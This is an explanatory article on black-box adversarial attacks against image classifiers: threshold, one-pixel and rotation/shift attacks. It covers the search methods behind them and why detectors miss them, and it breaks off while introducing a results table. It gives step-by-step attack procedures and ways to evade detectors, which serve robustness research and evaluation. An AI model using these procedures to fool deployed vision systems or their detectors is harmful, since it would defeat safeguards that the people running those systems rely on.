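# Threshold, pixel and spatial-transformation attacks on image classifiers, and which detection signals miss them

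## Classifiers, black-box attacks and detectors

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". An adversarial example is a picture that has been altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label while a person would still give the right one. An attack is a procedure for producing such a picture. Some attacks require a copy of the network, while others require only the ability to submit pictures and see the output. Three attacks of the second kind are the threshold attack, which shifts many pixel values slightly; the pixel attack, which changes a few pixels by any amount; and the spatial-transformation attack, which rotates and shifts the whole image.

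One defence adds a detector, a second program that rejects suspicious inputs, to an unchanged classifier. Detectors measure different things, and a measurement that changes a lot under one attack may hardly change under another.

### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is an array of numbers. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. (Many programs divide by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1.)

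Three image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cats, ships and trucks, at 32 × 32 pixels, so each image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes, and detector studies often use only a small subset or a shrunken version of it. Results on MNIST often do not hold on other datasets. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detection methods and found that the one they rated most effective on MNIST was useless on CIFAR-10.

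The network passes the array through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and these inner values are the network's features. The last layer gives one number per class, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for ship become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the highest probability, here cat, and the classifier's confidence is that probability, here 0.66.

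A classifier's confidence does not necessarily match how often it is right. Doubling the three logits leaves the label as cat but raises the confidence to 0.86. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) uses this effect as a defence. It multiplies the logits by a random factor before releasing the probabilities, which preserves the label but misleads an attacker who uses the probabilities to guide the attack.

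Every possible CIFAR-10 image can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions with one label each. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where two classes tie for the highest probability. Two tied classes can have a probability of at most 0.5 each, so an image that has just crossed the boundary has a confidence of about 0.5 or less, while the confidence for an image far beyond it can be close to 1.

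### Adversarial examples and black-box access

Carlini and Wagner define an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to a natural image x but that the classifier labels differently. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Closeness is a proxy for the human judgement that the picture still shows the same thing. The definition also assumes that the classifier labelled x correctly. Experimenters can ensure this by attacking only images that the classifier already gets right, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) did in *Learning to Verify*.

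A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel value would affect the classifier's error. A black-box attacker has neither and works from the classifier's outputs. The terms vary between papers. *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) calls an attacker who knows only inputs and outputs "gray-box". The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) calls that attacker "black-box" and uses "gray-box" for one who knows the training data but not the architecture. The review's usage is more common.

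An attacker can learn much more from a classifier's probabilities than from its label alone. Suppose a classifier gives an image 0.66 for cat and 0.24 for dog, a margin of 0.42. The attacker makes a small random change, submits the result, and gets back 0.60 and 0.31. The margin has shrunk to 0.29, so the attacker keeps the change and tries adding another. An attack that uses probabilities this way is called score-based. An attacker who receives only the label would have seen "cat" both times and learned very little.

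Decision-based attacks, which use only the label, therefore tend to start from an image the classifier already mislabels and move back towards the original. The Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced, starts from a heavily altered image and shrinks the alteration step by step while the label stays wrong. Dashtbani and colleagues put the best score-based attacks at a few dozen queries per image and decision-based attacks at thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts decision-based attacks at up to tens of thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical images. However, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* argues that most deployed systems do not reveal probabilities, which rules out score-based attacks.

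In an intermediate setting, the system returns probabilities for only the top few classes. *SoK* (Suya, 2023) adapted existing methods to this setting and beat earlier attacks, but the adapted methods still did worse than attacks that use labels alone. More information should help an attacker, so this probably reflects how little work had gone into the setting.

### Measuring the size of a change

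To say that x′ is close to x, one needs a distance. Take the difference between the two images, value by value. Three measures are in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity is the largest single difference, ignoring its sign.

If an attack changes a greyscale patch of four pixels from 120, 64, 200 and 30 to 123, 64, 196 and 30, the differences are 3, 0, −4 and 0. Two pixels differ, so L0 is 2. L2 is √(9 + 16) = 5. The largest absolute difference is 4, so L-infinity is 4.

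The choice of measure matters more on a whole image. Here are two possible changes to a CIFAR-10 image, on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Change | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves up or down by 8 | 1,024 | 443 | 8 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 442 | 255 |

A faint grain over the whole picture and a single bright dot can have practically the same L2 size, though they look nothing alike. An L-infinity limit of 8 allows the grain but not the dot, while an L0 limit of one pixel allows the dot but not the grain. (Some programs count colour values instead of pixels for L0, which would give 3,072 for the grain and 3 for the dot.) None of the three measures suits rotation, because turning a detailed picture by a few degrees changes a large share of its pixels, some by a lot, though a person sees the same object.

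### What a detector does

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a cut-off to decide whether to accept or reject the input. The simplest version uses the classifier's confidence as the score and rejects anything below, say, 0.6. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network, the verifier, and define the score as 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's label. Their detector rejects inputs with high scores. For example, if the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier assigns "dog" a probability of only 0.05, the score is 0.95.

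Defenders set the cut-off using clean (unattacked) images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) explains that a defender cannot know in advance what attacks will look like, but can collect ordinary images and see how they score. The defender decides what share of clean images it is acceptable to reject and sets the cut-off to reject that share. Vashagh and Razavi-Far chose 5%, so their cut-off is the 95th percentile of clean scores, computed separately for each label the classifier can give. The share rejected differs slightly on new clean images, and theirs was between 5.1% and 5.6%, depending on the dataset.

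A detector's cut-off is meaningful only for the score it applies to. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a detector that compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. On MNIST images, keeping false alarms below 5% required a cut-off of 0.0005 with one way of simplifying and 0.0029 with another. The literature often calls the cut-off a "threshold", but in the threshold attack that word refers to th, the limit on how much the attacker may change.

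### Detection rate and false positive rate

Two rates measure how well a detector works at a given cut-off. The false positive rate is the share of clean images it rejects, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects. In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues calculate the detection rate using only the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier.

A detector's detection rate and false positive rate mean little separately. In a made-up example, a detector examines 1,000 clean images and 1,000 adversarial examples and rejects 100 of each, so both rates are 10%. A program that rejected one in ten images at random would do equally well. Half of all the inputs are adversarial, and so are half of the rejected ones, so a rejection is no evidence that an image is adversarial. Carlini and Wagner found that two early detectors could reach a 70% detection rate on CIFAR-10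 only by rejecting 40% of the clean images, which is better than chance but still poor. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

Much of the work on detectors uses a false positive rate of 5% or 10%, which is high when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 images in 100,000 are adversarial. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate would reject 90 adversarial images and 9,990 clean ones.

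The detection rate also depends on how failed attacks are counted. In an invented example, an attack alters 1,000 images, of which 600 fool the classifier and 400 do not. The detector rejects 300 of the 600 and 40 of the 400. The detection rate is 300/600, or 50%, on successful attacks and 340/1,000, or 34%, on all attacked images. Some authors also give credit for the 360 failed attacks that the detector let through, because the classifier labelled them correctly anyway, which raises the figure to 700/1,000, or 70%. Each figure is defensible as long as the author says which it is.

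A detector's rejection rate can differ considerably depending on whether failed attacks are counted. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested SFAD (Selective and Feature based Adversarial Detection), a detector that combines several signals, including low confidence from its own classifier. On MNIST, the attacked classifier still correctly labelled 77.6% of the images altered by the threshold attack, so most of the attacks had failed. The low-confidence signal rejected 85.5% of all the altered images and 99.2% of those that had fooled the classifier. It is debatable whether rejecting a failed attack is a success, since the image was tampered with but the classifier would have labelled it correctly.

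### Whether the attacker knows about the detector

An attacker may know different amounts about the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguish a zero-knowledge attacker, who does not know that a detector exists, from a perfect-knowledge attacker, who has the detector's parameters and looks for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector.

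Whether a detector works often depends on whether the attacker knows about it. One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner retested runs the network many times with random parts switched off and rejects images on which the answers vary. When a strong attack was used by someone unaware of the detector, it caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then rewrote the attack so that the network would still give the wrong label with random parts switched off, and this fooled the detector 98% of the time. The required change to a CIFAR-10 image was about five times larger, though still too small to see.

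Confidence also works poorly as a detection score when the attacker targets it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and optimized each one for high confidence in the wrong label. With its cut-off set for 5% false positives, the confidence detector caught 0.5% of the successful attacks. Random rejection at the same rate would have caught 5%, so the detector rejected adversarial examples less often than clean images. Their own verifier caught 39% under an attack aimed at it.

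Those attackers had access to gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks, so the figures do not directly apply to threshold, pixel or spatial-transformation attacks. But a black-box attacker who can submit images to the whole system and see which ones it rejects can also search for an image that is both mislabelled and accepted. Aldahdooh and colleagues did not test this with SFAD. They assumed an attacker unaware of the detector, so their detection rates hold only for that attacker.

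## Threshold and pixel attacks

The threshold attack and the pixel attack solve the same problem under different limits. Both start from an image x that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker looks for a change ε, with one number for each colour value in the image, that pushes the probability of the correct class C as low as possible. Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, treat this as an optimisation problem:

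minimise F_C(x + ε) subject to ‖ε‖ ≤ th

Here F_C(x + ε) is the probability of class C for the altered image, ‖ε‖ is the size of the change and th is the largest size allowed. The pixel attack limits the L0 norm of the change, and the threshold attack limits its L-infinity norm. A targeted attack instead maximises the probability of the chosen wrong class.

An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class becomes more probable than C. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.90 to 0.40 and that of "dog" rises to 0.42, the label changes to "dog" and the attacker can stop. The formula does not reward a high probability for the wrong class.

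Both attacks are score-based, since they use the classifier's probabilities to rank possible changes.

### What the two limits allow

The parameter th limits how many pixels the pixel attack can change and how far the threshold attack can shift each colour value. With th = 10 on a CIFAR-10 image, the pixel attack can change up to 10 of the 1,024 pixels to any colour, while the threshold attack can change all 3,072 colour values by up to 10 each on the 0 to 255 scale.

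The pixel attack is sparse, meaning that it leaves almost all of the image unchanged, but the threshold attack is not. People often group the two together, probably partly because they share notation. In the *art.attacks.evasion* documentation for Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for running attacks, the parameter th has the same one-line description for both.

The limits also lead to searches of very different sizes. Each altered pixel is described by two coordinates and three colour values, so a candidate for the pixel attack has 5 × th numbers, from 5 for one pixel to 50 for ten. A candidate for the threshold attack always has 3,072 numbers, because th only limits how far each number may move.

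If colour values are whole numbers, a one-pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 × 256³ possible results, or about 17 billion. A threshold attack with th = 1 can lower each value by one, raise it by one or leave it unchanged, which gives up to 3³⁰⁷² results, a number with 1,466 digits. The attacker can't try them all, so they need a search method that uses the results of earlier attempts, usually differential evolution or CMA-ES.

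### Differential evolution

Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by combining them. It uses only the score of each candidate, so it works without gradients. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to single pixels as follows:

1. Create 400 random candidates, each a list of five numbers: column, row, red, green and blue.
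2. For each candidate, make a child. Pick three members of the population at random, take the first, and add half the difference between the second and the third.
3. Paint the child's pixel onto the original image, submit the image and read the probabilities.
4. Compare the child with its parent, the candidate that holds the same place in the population, and keep the better one.
5. Repeat for up to 100 generations.

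Suppose the three members are (12, 20, 200, 30, 60), (18, 9, 240, 100, 20) and (10, 15, 160, 140, 80). The second minus the third is (8, −6, 80, −40, −60), half of which is (4, −3, 40, −20, −30). Adding this to the first gives (16, 17, 240, 10, 30), a bright red pixel near the middle of the image. If the parent's pixel lowered the probability of "cat" to 0.71 and the red pixel lowers it to 0.58, the red pixel replaces the parent. The attack succeeds if a later child lowers "cat" to 0.38 with "dog" at 0.45.

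Su and colleagues' formula has a plus sign between the second and third members. This looks like a misprint, because their follow-up paper, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), gives the same formula but describes the step as adding a difference, which is the standard method.

The step size adjusts automatically because it depends on the differences between candidates. At first the candidates are spread across the image, so the differences are large. As the survivors gather around a few promising positions and colours, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Each child competes only with its own parent, which slows this gathering because one very good candidate cannot immediately replace the other 399.

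The search can also end early. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 images, Su and colleagues stopped once the target class's probability passed 50%. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, they stopped once the true class's probability fell below 5%, then checked whether a wrong class had the highest probability.

Some children have values outside the permitted range, such as a red value of 270. In differential evolution, Kotyan and Vargas replaced such values with random valid ones. They also made positions wrap around, so a pixel that leaves the image on the right reappears on the left. The candidate always has exactly five numbers per pixel, so the attack cannot exceed its limit on the number of pixels.

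With this method, Su and colleagues needed an average of between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on an ImageNet network. Dashtbani and colleagues estimate that the best score-based attacks now need a few dozen.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a probability distribution and reshapes that distribution after each round. The distribution has a centre, an overall step size and a covariance matrix, a table of which numbers tend to change together. In each round, the program scores a batch of candidates, moves the centre towards the best ones and adjusts the matrix to make similar steps more likely. It also increases or decreases the step size depending on how the search is going.

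Take a greyscale patch of four pixels with values 120, 64, 200 and 30, and let th be 3. In this invented example, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 and the first batch has four candidates, rounded to whole numbers:

| Change to the four values | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|
| +1, −1, 0, +1 | 0.66 |
| −1, 0, +1, −1 | 0.73 |
| +1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.64 |
| 0, +1, +1, 0 | 0.71 |

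The first and third candidates did best. Their average is (+1, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5), and the next batch is centred close to that, although the real method gives better candidates more weight in the average. Both good candidates raised the first pixel and neither raised the third, so the search moves the same way. Any change beyond +3 or −3 is cut back to the limit. After more rounds, the change might be (+3, −2, −3, +3), which turns the patch into 123, 62, 197 and 33. If the correct class now has 0.41 and another class has 0.43, the attack has succeeded without changing any value by more than 3.

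For the threshold attack on CIFAR-10, Kotyan and Vargas started with a step size of th/4 and allowed 39,200 evaluations per image. With 3,072 numbers to search over, the usual formula gives a batch size of 28, which would mean 1,400 rounds. The full covariance matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries, so 39,200 evaluations allow only a rough estimate of it. Much of the progress probably comes from moving the centre of the search distribution.

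Kotyan and Vargas used 100 images to compare CMA-ES and differential evolution on ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network, and CapsNet, which groups features into small vectors and decides for each image how to pass them on to the next layer. For the threshold attack, CMA-ES did better at every limit on both networks. With th = 1 on ResNet, it fooled the classifier on 33% of the images, against 5% for differential evolution. With th = 10 on CapsNet, it fooled the classifier on 97%, against 23%. Differential evolution did worse even though its settings, 3,072 candidates for 100 generations, allowed about 307,200 evaluations, nearly eight times as many as CMA-ES. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that differential evolution lets some of the values settle too early.

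For the pixel attack, the paper calls the comparison between differential evolution and CMA-ES a draw, but differential evolution wins six of the eight cases in its table. Changing one pixel fooled ResNet on 24% of images with differential evolution and on 12% with CMA-ES. The main experiments still use CMA-ES for both attacks, so the pixel results probably understate what the pixel attack can do.

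### How often one pixel is enough

Su and colleagues attacked the convolutional networks AllConv, Network in Network and VGG16. They first used Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 300,000 images, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or containing bad pixels. For each network, they picked 500 images at random and ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every wrong class. They counted the untargeted attack on an image as successful if any of the nine worked.

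They then repeated the experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test set, with direct untargeted attacks on 500 images. The results were quite different:

| Network | Kaggle images: success | Kaggle images: mean confidence | Original images: success | Original images: mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 79.4% | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 60.1% |
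| VGG16 | 63.5% | 65.3% | 31.4% | 53.6% |

The original test set is a better guide than the Kaggle average of 68.36%, which the abstract gives and people tend to repeat. In the Kaggle experiment, Su and colleagues included images that the network already got wrong, between 12% and 15% of the total, and used the network's own label as the "true" one. If the network labelled a cat as a dog and changing one pixel switched the label to "cat", the attack counted as a success even though it had corrected an error. On the original test set, they used only images that the network labelled correctly. Those images are also cleaner, and the networks are more accurate and more confident on them.

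Changing one pixel therefore fooled these networks on roughly a quarter to a third of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The networks' average confidence in the wrong labels was low, between 54% and 60%.

Success also depends on the target class. Changing one pixel could often make the classifier label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as a car. On the Kaggle images, the untargeted success rate against AllConv rose from 68.7% with one pixel to 86.5% with three.

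To test whether the evolutionary search helped, Su and colleagues also changed random pixels in the Kaggle images to random colours. This worked on 49.7% of images for AllConv and 41.7% for Network in Network, but only 15.6% for VGG16. The comparison is hard to interpret because they describe the random search as 100 attempts per image but also say both methods had 80,000 evaluations. Still, vulnerable pixels must be fairly common for the first two networks if random search finds them so often.

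Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an early deep network, on 150 ImageNet images of 227 × 227 pixels. Altering one pixel out of more than 51,000 changed the label for 16% of the images. The mean confidence was only 22.9%, which they attribute to the search objective, since the search lowered the probability of the true class without raising that of any other class in particular.

A single altered pixel may be easy to see. On the CIFAR-10 networks, each colour channel of the pixel changed by an average of 123 to 145 out of 255. In their follow-up paper, Su and colleagues tried to make the change less visible by spreading it over five pixels and using a search objective that penalised large colour changes. The average change per channel fell to about 19, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 78% of images for the same three types of network. As in the Kaggle experiment, the starting label was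 the network's own prediction. Mean confidence was also much higher, ranging from 73% for VGG16 to almost 100% for AllConv. Low confidence is common after a pixel attack, but an attacker can avoid it by changing the search objective and altering a few more pixels.

### Results across networks and defences

Kotyan and Vargas ran both attacks on seven undefended networks and three defended versions of ResNet, using 100 random CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded. (Kotyan and Vargas use the confusing name "adversarial accuracy" for this.)

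| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Pixel attack, th = 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 | Threshold attack, th = 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 95.1% | 11 / 55 / 75 / 94 | 15 / 97 / 98 / 100 |
| DenseNet | 94.5% | 9 / 43 / 66 / 78 | 23 / 68 / 72 / 74 |
| ResNet | 92.7% | 12 / 52 / 73 / 85 | 33 / 71 / 76 / 83 |
| Network in Network | 90.9% | 18 / 62 / 81 / 90 | 11 / 86 / 88 / 92 |
| AllConv | 88.5% | 11 / 31 / 57 / 77 | 9 / 70 / 73 / 75 |
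| CapsNet | 79.0% | 21 / 37 / 49 / 57 | 13 / 34 / 72 / 97 |
| LeNet | 73.6% | 58 / 86 / 94 / 99 | 44 / 96 / 100 / 100 |
| ResNet with adversarial training | 87.1% | 22 / 52 / 66 / 86 | 3 / 12 / 25 / 57 |
| ResNet with total variance minimisation | 47.6% | 16 / 12 / 20 / 24 | 4 / 4 / 6 / 14 |
| ResNet with feature squeezing | 92.4% | 17 / 49 / 69 / 78 | 26 / 63 / 66 / 74 |

No network resisted every attack at any limit. For the deeper convolutional networks, raising th from 1 to 3 in the threshold attack increased the success rate from 9–33% to 68–97%. The images still classified correctly at th = 3 were much harder to attack successfully.

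CapsNet withstood the pixel attack better than the other undefended networks once five or more pixels could change, and the attack still failed on 12 of 100 images with 127 altered pixels. The threshold attack with th = 10, however, succeeded on nearly all the images. Kotyan and Vargas present this table as using CMA-ES throughout, but the CapsNet pixel results match their earlier results for differential evolution. With CMA-ES, the attack's success rate at ten pixels was 41% rather than 57%, so CapsNet would look even more resistant.

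Adversarial training had the clearest effect of the three defences. It adds adversarial examples to the training images, here generated by projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack with an L-infinity limit. The defence cut the success rate of the threshold attack with th = 3 from 71% to 12%, but the three-pixel attack's success rate stayed at 52%. Kotyan and Vargas conclude that training against changes under one limit may do little against changes under another.

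Total variance minimisation, which smooths out variation between neighbouring pixels, appears to give the best protection, but the classifier was right on only 47.6% of clean images. Feature squeezing, which simplifies the image, made little difference to either attack. The experiment measured only the classifier's errors, so it doesn't show whether a detector would have rejected the images.

Differences of a few percentage points in this table mean little. With 100 images, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and a measured 12% is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 20%. The row for total variance minimisation shows this noise, since the three-pixel attack succeeded less often than the one-pixel attack even though an attacker allowed three pixels can change fewer. In a second experiment with different images, the one-pixel attack fooled ResNet on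 29% of them instead of 12%, and the rates for WideResNet, DenseNet and AllConv roughly doubled. Large contrasts, such as the effect of adversarial training, are much more reliable than the ranking of similar networks.

In that second experiment, Kotyan and Vargas also compared the threshold attack with white-box attacks. PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8 fooled ResNet on only 55% of images, while the black-box threshold attack reached 83% with th = 10. The PGD result is surprisingly low, because PGD at that limit normally fools an undefended CIFAR-10 network on almost every image. The most likely explanation is a weak PGD set-up, so the comparison is poor evidence that the threshold attack is unusually strong.

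The two attacks find partly different weaknesses. With th = 10, their success rates on ResNet differed by only two percentage points, but around 17% of the images were vulnerable to just one of them. Kotyan and Vargas also found that images from the pixel attack were less likely than those from the threshold attack to fool a second network. The vulnerable pixel positions seem to depend more on the particular network than the faint whole-image patterns do.

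### Checking the size of the changes

In Kotyan and Vargas's table of mean L2 distances, the perturbation of the threshold attack with th = 1 is between 20% and 23% of that of the one-pixel attack. The mean is about 39 on all seven networks for the threshold attack, and between 172 and 192 for the one-pixel attack. Kotyan and Vargas state a lower figure, that the threshold attack needs only about 12% of the one-pixel attack's perturbation for similar results. Comparing the threshold attack with the five-pixel attack does give a ratio close to 12%, but the five-pixel attack fooled far more images, so the results are not similar.

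Which attack makes the smaller change also depends on the measure. The threshold attack's L2 distance of 39.2 corresponds to about half of the 3,072 values moving by one step. Its L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them, is at least 1,500. Changing a single pixel can contribute at most 3 × 255 = 765, so by L1 the threshold attack makes the larger change, by a factor of about two or more.

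In another error, Kotyan and Vargas give 765 as the largest possible L2 distance for a one-pixel attack. That is the largest L1 distance, and the largest L2 distance is √(3 × 255²), or about 442. They use the figure to argue that an L2 limit alone does not keep an image recognisable, and show an image that a person can no longer recognise at an L2 distance of 356 from the original. Since 356 is also below 442, the example still supports their argument. Both 765 and 356 appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019).

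### Running the attacks in standard software

Researchers who test detectors usually take these attacks from a library, and the default settings can change what the attack does. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the default method is differential evolution for the pixel attack and CMA-ES for the threshold attack, which were the better methods for those attacks in the comparison above. The default maximum is 100 iterations.

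By default, the limit `th` is unset for both attacks, and according to the documentation, the program then searches for the smallest limit at which the attack works. One image may need a single altered pixel and another may need 40, so a success rate from this mode does not correspond to any fixed limit. Reporting only "the pixel attack with default settings" therefore omits how many pixels changed. Using the smallest limit also tends to leave images just across the decision boundary, where confidence is low, so a confidence-based detector can catch them more easily.

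The documentation does not specify whether the search ends as soon as the label changes, or what the program returns when the attack fails. It does specify that LowProFool, another attack in the same library, returns the original input after a failure. If the pixel or threshold attack did the same, any failures would leave clean images in the supposedly attacked set, and a detector would be right to accept them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by running the classifier on every returned image, comparing each image with its original, and reporting failures separately.

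Default settings can also make an attack much weaker than the published version. The Torchattacks library's one-pixel attack defaults to a population of 10 and 10 steps, which implies about 100 candidates per image. Su and colleagues' settings allow about 40,000. A network or detector that withstands the default version may still fail against the original.

### Patches and later sparse attacks

Like a pixel attack, an adversarial patch leaves most of the image unchanged, but the patch is one connected region, often large enough for anyone to notice. Its maker relies on people not recognising it as an attack, even if they see it. The patch attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox optimises a patch while rotating and rescaling it at random, so that the same patch works on many images and in many positions. A pixel attack chooses separate pixels for one image, and moving them by a few places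 may make the attack fail.

Some newer attacks fall between threshold and pixel attacks. *STROKE* (2026) introduces a black-box attack that covers parts of an image with a few tilted rectangles whose total area is limited. Describing a rectangle takes only a few numbers, however many pixels it covers, which keeps the search small. In reruns on identical hardware, the attack took much less time than competing methods and remained effective.

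Newer attacks on free pixels have also replaced differential evolution with other methods. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce, 2019) notes that sparse attacks are potentially detectable because they change each altered pixel by a large amount. The paper describes a black-box attack that changes as few pixels as possible. The attack can also restrict changes to areas that already vary a lot and avoid straight horizontal and vertical edges, so that the altered pixels are hard to see. Pixle, described in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), uses random search to alter a small number of pixels.

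Sparse-RS (sparse random search) is the most important of the later black-box methods. It picks a set of pixels, gives them random values, then repeatedly tries changes to the set and keeps those that help. On ordinary ImageNet classifiers, it can succeed on almost every image by altering 0.1% of the pixels, or about 50 in a 224 × 224 image.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes the current standard test for sparse attacks, which combines Sparse-RS with two white-box attacks and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. On networks trained with sparse attacks, Sparse-RS left between 35% and 61% of the images unbroken, so a black-box attacker can still fool many networks built to resist such changes. The paper says Sparse-RS is inefficient mainly because it chooses pixels without using gradients, even where a gradient would show which ones matter.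 The paper's own attack uses gradients to propose changes, so it needs white-box access.

A black-box attacker can get some of that guidance from a surrogate, a separate network that the attacker has full access to. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) use a surrogate to rank pixels by how much they are likely to matter. The attack then tries changing one pixel at a time on the real classifier and keeps the changes that help. The researchers report state-of-the-art success rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with changes that people cannot see. They tested convolutional networks and Transformers, a newer type of network that neither Su and colleagues nor Kotyan and Vargas tested.

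## Spatial-transformation attacks

In a spatial-transformation attack, the attacker controls three numbers, a horizontal shift δu, a vertical shift δv and an angle θ, and looks for the combination with the highest loss:

maximise L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y)

Here T(x; δu, δv, θ) is the rotated and shifted image, y is the correct label and L is the classifier's loss, which rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.11 and 0.05 gives 3.0. The aim is therefore the same as in the threshold and pixel attacks. The attack limit is a range for each of δu, δv and θ, such as ±30° for the angle θ.

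A spatial-transformation attack requires choosing only three numbers, whereas a threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 image can change 3,072. The attacker can try a few hundred combinations and needs only the predicted label to see whether one has worked, so hiding the classifier's probabilities does not prevent the attack.

### How the pixels move

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measure positions from the centre of the image. The pixel at (u, v) moves to (u′, v′), where

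u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The centre of a 32 × 32 image lies between the four middle pixels, so one corner pixel is at (15.5, 15.5) relative to the centre. Rotating the image by 30° moves this pixel about 11 pixels, to (5.7, 21.2), which is outside the frame because the frame ends 16 pixels from the centre. The same rotation moves a pixel next to the centre, at (0.5, 0.5), by less than 0.4 of a pixel. A shift then moves every pixel by the same amount.

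The new positions are rarely whole numbers, so programs usually work backwards. For each pixel of the new image, they compute where in the original it came from and blend the four original pixels around that point, giving nearer pixels more weight. This is called bilinear interpolation. For example, suppose the top two pixels have values 100 and 120, the bottom two have values 200 and 40, and the point lies 0.3 of the way from left to right and 0.6 of the way from top to bottom. The weights, in the same order, are 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18, and the new value is 133.6. A blend is never brighter than the brightest of its four sources or darker than the darkest, so interpolation tends to smooth an image slightly.

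Rotating a square image by 30° also leaves four empty triangles at the corners of the frame, together about 15% of its area, and cuts off an equal area of the picture. Shifting a 32 × 32 image by three pixels in both directions leaves 18% of the frame empty. A program can fill the gap with black or with a mirror image of the nearby content. For shifts, it can also move the pixels that leave one side to the opposite side, which is called a cyclic shift. A crop-shift avoids the gap by cutting a slightly different window out of a larger picture, much as if the camera had turned a little.

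### Why the usual distances do not fit

The table gives the distance from a 32 × 32 black image with a white 16 × 16 square in the middle to each of three altered versions. To keep the counting simple, each pixel of the rotated version takes the value of the nearest original pixel instead of a blend of nearby pixels.

| Change | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square moves one pixel to the right | 32 | 2,498 | 255 |
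| Square moves three pixels right and three down | 174 | 5,826 | 255 |
| Square turns by 30° | 80 | 3,950 | 255 |

Even the one-pixel move has the largest possible L-infinity distance and an L2 distance more than five times that of a faint grain that changes every colour value by 8. A person would see the same white square in every version and might not notice the one-pixel move.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) also use a one-pixel shift in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* to argue that L2 is a poor measure of what people notice. Raising the limit on pixel changes would not help, since an L-infinity limit of 255 allows an attacker to replace the picture with any other. Limits on rotation and shift are much closer to what a person would accept as the same picture.

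### Grid, random and gradient search

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size, which they set at 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for 299 × 299 ImageNet images. They filled the exposed area with black. The targets were a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets for the other two datasets. They compared three ways of searching:

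- Grid search tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, 775 in all.
- Worst-of-k picks k combinations at random and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. They used k = 10.
- Gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 small steps in the direction that raises the loss. It is a white-box method.

The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on the test images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The third column gives accuracy under a single random transformation, without any search.

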